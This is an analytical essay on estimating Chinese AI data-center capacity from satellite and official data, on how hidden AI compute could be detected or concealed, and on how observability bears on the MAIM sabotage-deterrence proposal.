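The assumption that the chips are 910Cs is weaker at VNET's Ulanqab campus, because VNET runs data centers for other companies and ByteDance is only the possible owner and user of them. Epoch AI estimates 221 MW and 123,000 H100-equivalents there on that assumption.

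Chinese AI companies still use Nvidia hardware when they can get it, according to Epoch's study of Huawei. If the campus had chips like those at Colossus 2, the same 221 MW would provide about 260,000 H100-equivalents. If Nvidia chips used only half of that power, the campus would have about 190,000. An American official judging the effect of export controls would want to know which estimate is right, but couldn't tell from the cooling equipment.

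VNET's lead over Horinger is also uncertain. Epoch's entry for VNET mentions no discount for empty racks. Without the 76 percent discount, Horinger's three running buildings would have 224 MW, almost exactly the same as VNET's four. Epoch also estimates about 15 percent more computing per megawatt at VNET than in the Horinger buildings where it assumes only 910Cs, so it must be using different figures for the same chip's power or performance. Cottier and Bye say only that VNET's campus is likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

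There is less evidence that VNET's buildings are running. Epoch's timeline for them includes no sightings of moving fans or vapor. Land clearing began in March 2024, and five buildings were under construction by February 2025. Epoch assumed that each building opened three months after it was structurally complete, which puts one opening in July 2025, two in November and a fourth in December.

Company statements don't establish when this campus opened. People's Daily's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) reports that the first phase of VNET's computing cluster in Ulanqab has been operating since October 2024, but Epoch's satellite image from February 2025 shows that none of the campus's five buildings had a finished roof. The statement may refer to other VNET buildings in the city. Applying it to this campus would put the opening about nine months too early.

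Epoch expects the campus to reach 700 MW and 388,000 H100-equivalents in late 2027, more than three times its current size.

### What Chinese officials report

China's authorities report computing capacity in petaflops, or 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second. *Inner Mongolia flexing green computing, AI biz strengths* (Li and Yuan, 2026) cites National Data Administration figures showing that the country had 2.45 million petaflops of "intelligent" computing, the official term for AI capacity, at the end of July 2026. The article puts Inner Mongolia's share at 326,000 petaflops. People's Daily gives 363,000 for August, but that figure apparently covers all types of computing.

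The published figures don't specify what kind of calculation officials are counting, which an analyst has to know to compare these totals with Epoch's estimates. AI chips typically work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so the total for the same building can be about twice as high if officials count 8-bit calculations.

Epoch's estimates come to about 160,000 petaflops at 8 bits for Horinger and 243,000 for VNET. The sum, 403,000, is more than the official total for the whole region, so officials are probably counting at 16 bits, unless Epoch's estimates are much too high. Huawei also seems to count at 16 bits in its advertising. Gizmochina's *Huawei Cloud reports 250% growth in AI computing power* (2025) quotes 300 petaflops for a system of 384 chips, or 0.78 per chip, which is about half of the 910C's 8-bit performance.

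At 16 bits, one H100-equivalent is almost exactly one petaflop, so the Horinger campus would have about 80,000 petaflops. The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects* reports 143,000 petaflops of AI capacity across 62 computing centers in the Horinger New Area. The campus would account for a little over half of that, which is possible for the zone's largest AI campus but would leave only about 63,000 petaflops for the other 61 centers.

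#### A check on Building 5

The growth in the official totals is harder to reconcile with Epoch's timeline. Hohhot, the city that includes Horinger, passed 125,000 petaflops of computing capacity during the five-year plan that ended in 2025, according to Lian (2026), an article on the website of China's National Bureau of Statistics. By August 2026 it had 150,000, according to *呼和浩特：绿电筑云 算力向新* (Yang, Jia and Xiong, 2026), so it had added at most 25,000 petaflops in about eight months.

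Over the same period, Epoch counts two new buildings at Horinger, with about 22,000 petaflops in Building 4 and 40,000 in Building 5. Building 4 alone would fit within the city's growth in computing capacity, but the two buildings together are about two and a half times that growth.

The simplest explanation is that officials compiled the August total before Building 5 opened. It is also possible that the building's fans were running but many of its racks were still empty, in which case Epoch's 81,000 is too high. Local officials use these figures to attract investment, so they have little reason to leave out a large new building for long. If the next total for Hohhot is still close to 150,000, Epoch's estimate for Building 5 will look doubtful.

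#### Capacity and electricity in Ulanqab

Ulanqab has 172,000 petaflops in operation, according to The Next Web. At 16-bit precision, Epoch's estimate for VNET would be about 120,000 petaflops, or 70 percent of the city's total. That seems too much for one campus, since Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud operates nearly half of the city's data centers. Alibaba's buildings could mostly hold ordinary servers, which add few petaflops, but VNET's buildings could also be partly empty.

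Local data centers also use enough electricity for Epoch's estimate to be right. Caixin Global reports that internet data services in Ulanqab used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, 85 percent more than a year earlier. That is an average of about 920 MW over 181 days, while VNET's campus would use 309 MW at full load and a peak PUE of 1.4. But the city's total includes ordinary cloud services and doesn't show how much any one campus used.

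#### Announced capacity

Companies can claim far more computing capacity than official totals show. China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) reports that Envision, a Chinese renewable energy company, has finished a building in Ulanqab that it says can run 1 million AI chips and deliver at least 1 million petaflops. This claimed capacity is about three times the official AI capacity of all Inner Mongolia.

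The building may be able to hold that many chips, but it is very unlikely to have them. Epoch estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, for all its customers. The Next Web notes that Envision has not named the chips or said how much power the site is using. Adding Envision's figure to Inner Mongolia's official total would quadruple the region's apparent capacity.

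China's reported national total of 2.45 million petaflops is more useful for judging its position. If officials count at 16 bits, that is about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a little more than twice the estimate for Colossus 2. If they count at 8 bits, it is about 1.2 million, and Colossus 2, a single American site, has nearly as much AI computing capacity as China reports for the whole country.

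## Searching for sites meant to stay hidden

Huawei's Horinger campus began with an official ceremony, and SpaceX described Colossus 2 in an investor filing, so analysts knew where to point a satellite and roughly what they would find. A government that suspects a rival of running a secret data center has to search a whole country. An estimate for Horinger that is off by 20 percent is still useful, but a government that checks a million buildings and misses the one secret site has failed.

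Public searches miss many data centers even when nobody is hiding them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used public data to list more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, each with at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading system when it started up, but estimates its own coverage at only 10 to 20 percent. Epoch AI's newer map does better, though 404 Media quotes Epoch's warning that some data centers will be too obscure to appear in any news story, rumor or database. Most of the missing ones presumably belong to ordinary businesses with no reason to advertise them, so a secret site would be hard to pick out from the many other unlisted buildings.

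### How the signs fade with size

Koopmanschap and Barten examine what an outsider could notice at sites of four sizes, from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to 100. They assume each H100-equivalent draws roughly 1 kilowatt.

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would use about 100 MW and have more computing capacity than Horinger's three running buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think such a site would be hard but not impossible to hide.

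A set of 10,000 computers fits into a building of about 2,000 square meters but still gives off 10 MW of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a site to have a row of cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant, equipment that makes economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A small building with a row of towers would therefore look odd.

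At 1,000, manufacturers' standard designs use air-cooled chillers, which hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and midsize offices also use. At 100, everything fits into a 12-meter container, and the equipment outside looks like ordinary air conditioning.

A site's electricity use becomes less distinctive too:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Data centers worldwide at least this big | Other users with a similar constant load |
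|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Smelters, paper mills, chip factories, cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 | Large hospitals, hotels, cold stores, telephone exchanges |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Midsize businesses, of which the United States has millions |

The counts come from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim, who thought they had probably missed some Chinese sites and some that companies run for themselves.

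Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents and much harder to detect below that. But when a site is deliberately concealed, they rate satellite images as only partly effective at 100,000 H100-equivalents and ineffective at 10,000, so they cannot rule out hidden sites anywhere in that range.

The 10 MW line depends on the owner's choice of cooling equipment. Stargate Abilene uses air-cooled chillers for buildings of more than 100 MW, so a 10 MW site could use them too. Ten chillers of about 1 MW each would be enough, and they would be much less unusual on a small building than an array of cooling towers.

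More efficient chips also let an owner hide more computing capacity in a building too small to stand out, because satellites detect the effects of power use rather than computing capacity. With 10 MW of IT power, an owner could run about 4,800 H100-equivalents at Horinger's 2.1 kilowatts each, or about 11,800 at Colossus 2's rate.

#### Clymer's classifier

Part of Koopmanschap and Barten's evidence for the 10 MW line comes from an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. They report that it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below that size. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and one of the smallest was a university's computing cluster.

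Four sites are too few to establish where detection fails. None was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test doesn't show whether the program would recognize a 6 MW site. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't say how many larger sites they tested, which matters because even if the program recognized all of 30 sites, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10 percent. They acknowledge that their 10 MW figure depends on this single analysis.

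They also don't report a false-positive rate, the share of other buildings that the classifier mistook for data centers. Without that rate, nobody can say how useful the classifier would be for searching a country.

#### What a small site could do

How much a hidden site matters depends partly on what an agreement forbids. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above a fixed number of operations. The limit is 10<sup>24</sup> in the strictest, 10<sup>25</sup> in another, and 10<sup>27</sup> in the other two.

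If each H100-equivalent achieves 40 percent of its peak 8-bit performance, it completes about 7.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. A hidden site would then reach the limits after roughly these times:

| H100-equivalents | 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 10<sup>27</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.5 hours | 1.5 days | 5 months |
| 10,000 | 1.5 days | 2 weeks | 4 years |
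| 1,000 | 2 weeks | 5 months | 40 years |
| 100 | 5 months | 4 years | 400 years |

Satellites are much better suited to enforcing the loosest limit, since a site would need about 100 MW to break it within a few months. They would be almost useless for enforcing the strictest limit, which a single container of chips could break in five months. If better algorithms force governments to lower their limits, the sites they have to find will get smaller.

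### Ten thousand false alarms

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when the target is rare. Suppose a country has a million large buildings, ten of which contain hidden AI data centers. A classifier that detects all ten and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others will produce about 10,010 alarms, of which only about one in a thousand will be real.

A government could afford to follow up every flagged site. At $1,000 for each sharp satellite image, it would spend about $10 million. If analysts could then dismiss 99 percent of the false alarms, 100 would remain alongside the ten real sites, and an intelligence agency could investigate each one.

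But if the program mistook a factory for a data center because it has cooling units, generators and a substation, an analyst may make the same mistake. If analysts could dismiss only 90 percent of the false alarms, 1,000 would remain. Owners who disguise their buildings make this worse, because to catch them analysts have to accept less obvious signs, which more innocent buildings share.

Electricity records would be a more independent check. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a building may look normal but use an abnormal amount of power, or the other way around. However, the rival's own utilities hold those records, and many large users are legitimate. In the US, for example, the government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with an estimated combined 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each.

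*AI and ISR* (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance) argues that AI is removing an old advantage for anyone trying to hide: satellites and other sensors collected far more data than analysts could examine. Its example is a mobile missile launcher, which may have moved by the time someone spots it. A data center is an easier target in one respect because it doesn't move. Once analysts have cleared a building, they don't need to check it again until it changes. But AI can't distinguish two buildings that look the same in the images.

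### Counting chips instead of buildings

A government can also start from the number of AI chips in the world and subtract those it can account for. The remainder is the most that could be at hidden sites.

Tracking AI chips is possible because so few companies can make advanced ones. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. They consider a secret factory for leading AI chips infeasible today. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also favors tracking chips over looking for secret data centers, partly because training can be spread over many sites.

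Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses manufacturers' revenue, company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports to estimate who has the chips. Using its data, Koopmanschap and Barten found that 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips could be traced to a named company. Epoch assigned 1.12 million of the rest to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners.

These are probably H100-equivalents rather than individual chips. Epoch estimates elsewhere that 660,000 H100-equivalents were about 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million.

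Most of the 3.36 million probably have ordinary owners. Epoch AI lists smaller cloud companies, projects backed by national governments, businesses that run their own models, and research labs. CoreWeave, one of the cloud companies, has 850 MW of active data center capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that someone could trace much of the remainder, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

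#### How loose the limit is

A million H100-equivalents is almost as much computing power as Colossus 2 has and about 12 times as much as Horinger has. That capacity could also be split among ten sites of 100,000 or a hundred of 10,000. Chip accounting therefore rules out only a hidden site so large that satellites would probably find it anyway.

The remainder is also small compared with the uncertainty in the total. A million chips is 5 percent of 20.2 million, so if Epoch had underestimated the world's stock by 5 percent, the number of missing chips would double.

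The stock has grown since then. In December 2026, Epoch's known sites had 15,100 MW of IT power and an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. At about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, that implies a world total of roughly 33 million H100-equivalents. If 5 percent were still missing, the limit would now be about 1.6 million.

A larger problem is that knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, but Epoch's ownership data doesn't show which country or building the chips are in. If a government secretly told a well-known company to equip a military site, those chips would still count as traced. Koopmanschap and Barten's limit applies only if the known owners aren't hiding anything.

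#### Smuggled chips

Smuggling into China shows that many chips can go untracked even when a government is trying to control them. Epoch AI's main figure for China excludes chips imported in violation of American export controls. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates those chips separately, using two methods.

Epoch estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of all China's AI computing capacity. The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts with indictments and news reports about diverted or missing chips, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced that total for false or exaggerated allegations, then increased it on the assumption that only about a quarter of the diversion had come to light, which gave about 530,000.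 The second multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the volume each might sell, which gave about 700,000.

A single case could involve enough chips for a major site. American prosecutors accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch's count. Prosecutors say explicitly that servers worth $510 million reached China, and other passages in the indictment suggest that at least half of the total did. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced far less through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, identifying 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips over three years, worth about $13.4 million in total.

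Missing chips aren't necessarily in hidden data centers, though. One dealer told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, which suggests many scattered buyers. Smuggled chips may also be in data centers already on Epoch's map, possibly including VNET's Ulanqab campus.

Outsiders can also underestimate China's own production. If Huawei made 10 percent more AI chips in 2026 than the 1.5 million Epoch expects, the extra chips would equal between 75,000 and 114,000 H100s, depending on the chip model. They could equip a site about as big as Horinger, and no one tallying China's chips would find any missing.

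#### What would remain under an agreement

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States and China could find 98.5 percent of existing chips if they cooperated, partly by using manufacturers' customer records. The remaining 1.5 percent of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents would be about 300,000.

A comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a more detailed estimate from the AI Futures Project. If China competently diverted chips for a year before an agreement, it could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The world has 20.2 million H100-equivalents, so that share is about 20,000 to 280,000 of them, which includes most of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out. The project wants such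 an agreement and so has a reason to think that cheating would be manageable, but it still expects a site of this size to be missed.

The same percentage means more chips as the world's stock grows. According to the comment, the project's median estimate for a secret Chinese program is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance of detection. That would fall within the estimated range only if the world had more than 100 million. The AI Futures Project nevertheless thinks the hidden remainder would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. That judgment is much less certain than the chip count, because it depends on how quickly algorithms improve and whether a secret program could copy them.

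### Underground, off the grid, spread out and in orbit

#### Tunnels

Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, has built a data center in tunnels under a hill in Guizhou province. The project shows that engineers can put a large data center underground, but Tencent publicized it, so it doesn't show that they could keep one secret.

An underground data center is hidden from view, but its heat still has to reach the surface. A cubic meter of air carries away about 18 kilojoules when it warms by 15 degrees Celsius, so removing 100 MW takes about 5,500 cubic meters of air a second. If the air moves at 10 meters a second, the site needs openings totaling 550 square meters, roughly the area of ten two-lane road tunnel mouths. A 10 MW site would need only one such opening. Water can carry the same heat through much smaller pipes, but it then has to be cooled or discharged outside.

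Going underground therefore does more to hide a small site than a large one. Digging also produces a lot of rock that trucks have to haul away. An image of the work would show that someone was building a tunnel, but not whether it was for a data center, a railway, a mine or a bunker.

Sensors can sometimes detect the vibration of underground fans and compressors. Koopmanschap and Barten say that the sensors have to be near the suspected site, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion rather than searching a country, and that an owner might be able to damp the vibrations.

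Without such access, a suspicion can be impossible to disprove. Webster's *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* suggests that a large military complex near Beijing could conceal an AI data center. Webster acknowledges there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that China would try to hide the evidence if it had a secret program. By that reasoning, even a perfect satellite image with no sign of a data center would not rule one out.

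#### On-site generation

Koopmanschap and Barten consider on-site generation an effective way for data centers of any size to evade power monitoring. It may also become less suspicious, because American policy is encouraging data centers to supply their own electricity.

A large data center that generates its own power from gas is still hard to hide from satellites, because it needs a steady supply of fuel and rows of turbines like those Cleanview counted at Colossus 2. A small gas plant would be harder to distinguish from a factory's own generators.

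#### Training across several sites

In ordinary training, chips combine their results about once a second, so they need extremely fast connections. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, lets each group of chips work alone for many steps before the groups exchange results. Clark (2025) describes a newer version, Streaming DiLoCo, that needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth and reaches similar quality with models of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). He points out that this undermines policies based on the assumption that AI development has to happen in large data centers.

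*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that sites with around 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run. Twenty such sites would have 100,000 chips in total, and each would use about 5 MW, which is below Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 MW threshold.

Spreading the chips out creates other risks for the owner. If each site had an independent 10 percent chance of discovery, a rival would have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one of the twenty. At 2 percent each, the chance would still be 33 percent. Each site also needs its own staff, power supply and deliveries, and one discovery could lead investigators to the others through shared suppliers.

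Decentralized training has not yet worked publicly at the largest scale. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (July 2026), the largest successful run had reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of leading models. That is reassuring about volunteers and small companies, but less so about a government, which could connect its sites with dedicated fiber. Google used several data centers to train Gemini Ultra in 2023. The article is more convincing about ordinary devices. It cites an estimate that training one leading model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, and no government could recruit that many in secret.

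#### Data centers in orbit

China and SpaceX both want to put AI data centers in orbit. *China unifies tech sector to build grid-free orbiting satellite AI data centers* (Morales, 2026) describes an alliance of Chinese chip and satellite companies, announced a week before Elon Musk presented SpaceX's AI1. *China's space-computing race moves beyond single satellites* (Yu, 2026) reports that Shanghai aims to reach gigawatt scale. So far the projects are small. In October, the Russian news site SecurityLab reported that eight more satellites had joined an orbital network intended for AI training.

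Orbit is a poor place to hide a large computer. Other countries detect launches and track satellites with radar and telescopes. A satellite has no surrounding air or water to carry away its heat, so it has to radiate it. At 27 degrees Celsius, a flat panel radiating 459 watts per square meter from each side would need an area of about 11,000 square meters to shed 10 MW, even if it absorbed no heat from the sun. Solar panels supplying 10 MW would cover about 25,000 square meters if they converted 30 percent of the sunlight.

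An observer could measure those panels and estimate the satellite's maximum power, much as Epoch estimates the power of data centers on the ground from their cooling units. A network of many small satellites would be harder to assess, since communications satellites also need solar panels and radiators. An orbital data center is therefore easy to find, but its purpose may be hard to determine, and inspectors can't easily visit it.

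### Informants and intercepted messages

A human source can give investigators an address. If a tip narrows the search from a million buildings to the thousand in one district, a program with a 1 percent false-alarm rate will produce about ten false alarms instead of 10,000. A source may also know what is inside the building and who uses it, which a photograph of the roof can't show.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives people a larger role than satellites. Three of its six layers of verification are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence work, while satellite images are only a supplement. But it rates the effectiveness of all three layers as unclear. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well the staff can lie. A government can gather intelligence without the other side's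 consent, but it may struggle to convince third parties without exposing its source.

Large projects are more vulnerable to leaks because more people have to know about them, including builders, electricians, chip buyers and researchers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller sites have fewer staff and attract less attention, so human sources become less likely at the same sizes where satellite images stop being useful.

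Intercepted computer traffic is of limited help. The heavy traffic in a training run stays on the data center's internal network, and Koopmanschap and Barten describe the external traffic as modest and irregular. Sites that train a model together have to exchange results, but methods like DiLoCo greatly reduce how much they send. Messages between officials, suppliers and engineers are likely to reveal more.

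AI may also make intercepted messages less reliable. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make technical intelligence cheap but also flood the world with disinformation and noise, so human sources will matter more. The CIA recruits human sources, so one would expect its journal to favor this view. The argument is still plausible for hidden data centers, since someone trying to mislead a rival could fake documents about sites that don't exist.

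#### Natanz and Fordow

Iran's secret nuclear plants show how images and human sources can work together, and how long the process can take. In August 2002, an exiled opposition group publicly described a nuclear site near Natanz. That December, an American research institute published satellite images of the site and concluded that it was probably a uranium enrichment plant. The images helped show what the site was for, but the public first learned its location from the opposition group.

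Fordow, a smaller enrichment plant, is inside a mountain near Qom. Iran reported it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on September 21, 2009, four days before the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced its existence. American officials said they had been watching it for years. The IAEA then obtained commercial satellite images showing construction there between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. Anyone could have bought those images, but without other information a buyer would have seen only tunneling at a mountain.

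Neither plant had started enriching uranium when it became public, and Fordow didn't start for more than two years afterward. Late discovery would matter more for a data center. Fordow was publicly exposed about three years after construction resumed, while buildings at Horinger take about two years to reach nearly full operation. A data center hidden for as long as Fordow could therefore have been training models for a year. Its operators could also have copied the finished models elsewhere, so finding the building would not undo the work.

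Natanz and Fordow are also cases where secrecy failed. They can't show how often it succeeds, because nobody can count the sites that remain hidden.

Governments may also know about a hidden site without saying so publicly. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* describes how outside researchers used commercial images to expose new Chinese missile silos. The US military command responsible for nuclear weapons then all but confirmed the discovery on Twitter. It had probably known about the silos long before, and may have kept quiet to protect its methods. A government hiding an AI data center would likewise not know whether its rival had found the site years earlier and said nothing.

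## Basing deterrence on what is seen: mutual assured AI malfunction

If a state finds a rival's secret site and keeps quiet, it protects its methods but does not deter the rival. A rival is deterred only if it knows what it must not do and believes that the other side would notice and respond. The best-known deterrence plan for AI is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Under MAIM, states sabotage any rival project that seeks sole dominance through AI.

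### The proposal

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that if only one state had superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, that state might be able to overpower every rival, including those with nuclear weapons. The state might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone. Rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to disrupt the project before it succeeds.

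The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. Under MAIM, states would instead act first. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because sabotage is fairly easy. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers that Hendrycks and Khoja consider too large and hot to bury easily. They also say that security at most AI companies is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A company that tried to fix all these weaknesses would fall behind its competitors.

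The proposed responses form a ladder:

1. Espionage, to learn what the rival is doing.
2. Covert sabotage. Insiders tamper with training data or with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or hackers quietly spoil a training run.
3. Open cyberattacks, for example on a data center's cooling system or a nearby power plant.
4. Physical attacks on data centers, which Hendrycks and colleagues think are probably unnecessary.
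5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The rival can back down at any step, and each step makes the next one more believable.

Several measures are meant to keep the arrangement stable. Governments would discuss in advance which projects would provoke an attack. They would avoid shielding their own projects so heavily that rivals could no longer disrupt them, and they would accept some transparency about their data centers, eventually including AI-assisted inspections. Owners would build data centers in remote places, so that a strike would kill few people. Colossus 1 is in the city of Memphis, which suggests that owners do not currently prioritize remote sites.

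A red line is the activity that a deterring state says will trigger its response. The main one in MAIM is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and build their own successors. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), quotes a post in which Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. Hendrycks expected a recursion to take months and thought that rivals could detect and disrupt it. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.)

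The plan therefore assumes that rivals can see much of each other's work. Hendrycks and colleagues say that undeclared data centers are "easily detected via satellite imagery", and they expect spies to uncover most of the rest. The satellite claim is reasonable for very large sites that nobody has tried to hide, but too strong for small or concealed ones.

### What the deterring state has to know

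Before it acts, a deterring state has to know that a project exists, where it is and how close it is to the red line. After an attack, it has to know whether the sabotage worked.

Satellites are most helpful for the first two. But a project may have no building of its own. Images of Colossus 1, for example, don't show who rents it, and analysts know the tenant is Anthropic only because the company announced it.

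An attacker also needs to know about every site a project could use. If it disabled half of a company's chips, the other half could do the same work in twice the time, or sooner if the company could rent replacements.

It is much harder to tell how close a project is to the red line, because a recursion could run on chips that a company already has. The AIs doing the research would run on inference hardware, and many of their experiments would be training runs. Most large AI companies already do both inference and training, so even a good meter on the site's power supply would show familiar kinds of work.

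The size of the site doesn't settle the question either. Suppose that 5,000 AIs working as researchers need two H100-equivalents each. At about 1 kW per H100-equivalent, they would use 10 MW, roughly 1 percent of the IT power at Colossus 2. Their experiments would probably need far more power, but an outsider could not tell those experiments from ones that human researchers designed.

Whether an observer can tell if sabotage worked depends on the method. Wrecked chillers would show up in an ordinary satellite image, and a building without cooling can't run its computers for long. A thermal image might show that the equipment had gone cold. If the site drew a gigawatt or more from the grid, distant instruments might detect the sudden drop in demand, but not its location.

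A hacker who spoils a training run leaves no such evidence, because the fans keep turning while the chips produce a worse model. The hacker would not know whether the owner had noticed. Abecassis points out that developers follow a model's performance closely during training and can restore a copy saved before the damage. He adds that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached.

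Satellites are therefore best at confirming the physical attacks near the top of the ladder, the ones a deterring state would most want to avoid. This could push a nervous government to escalate, since it could see the results of a missile strike but not of a quiet cyberattack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missiles alone and become dangerously unstable.

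Even a destroyed building doesn't prove that the project is over, since its owner may have kept copies of the models elsewhere.

### Arnold's observability problem

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that poor observation could make MAIM fail in two ways. American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it was surging ahead and order an attack, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might miss an important new model design and do nothing until it was too late. (AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, published this essay as well as Hendrycks and Khoja's reply.)

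Arnold expects such mistakes mainly because chips, computing capacity and data centers are unreliable measures of progress. Better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data may matter as much. His example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek developed it with much less infrastructure than leading American models required, and its success surprised senior American officials.

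He also thinks a breakthrough could come too quickly for spies or inspectors to react, and that they would have too many places to watch. At least a dozen American companies are developing advanced models, some of them at numerous worksites. Spying could also start a crisis, because a stolen secret that reveals how far a rival has come may also help the spy's country catch up.

Satellites avoid some of that last problem, since a photograph of a cooling tower doesn't reveal an algorithm. Arnold expects states to spread false information that understates their progress. Satellites wouldn't stop a government from lying about what its models can do, but they would make it harder to pass off a 900 MW site as a 90 MW one. But they don't solve the problem that R1 illustrates, because even perfect images of DeepSeek's data centers in late 2024 would not have shown how good the model was.

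Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, because states would be tempted to attack early. They argue that the talks and transparency MAIM includes should make such attacks less likely. This fairly answers the claim that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't solve the problem of poor visibility, and a government needs to see rival projects well if it plans to sabotage them.

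### Red lines that a rival can approach slowly

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. For example, a nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the defender can see the missiles coming in time to respond. Wildeford and Delaney conclude that MAIM lacks four of these features and may lack the other three.

AI development has no equivalent of a missile launch. A country could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem". They also doubt that a rival could judge how dangerous an AI was even if it were developed in the open.

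Hendrycks and Khoja say that comparing MAIM to nuclear deterrence holds it to the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation, so a state needs weapons that can survive a first strike and a way to know who attacked. MAIM depends on disrupting a project in advance, which requires neither.

This makes some of the seven features irrelevant but visibility more important. A state that plans to retaliate can wait until missiles are in the air, but one that plans to act first has to decide while the rival's AI is still fairly harmless, using evidence of what it might become.

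Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold. Delaney similarly argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that although it is unclear what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, the uncertainty still restrains Russia.

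In both examples, the defender would know that something had happened, because a blackout is hard to miss and radar can usually detect a jet. But a recursion might begin with no outward sign, so the deterring state would be unsure whether it had begun as well as where to draw the line.

Abecassis finds a circular argument in the proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. But a state can't make a convincing threat unless it can detect a violation, and it may need the inspections to do that.

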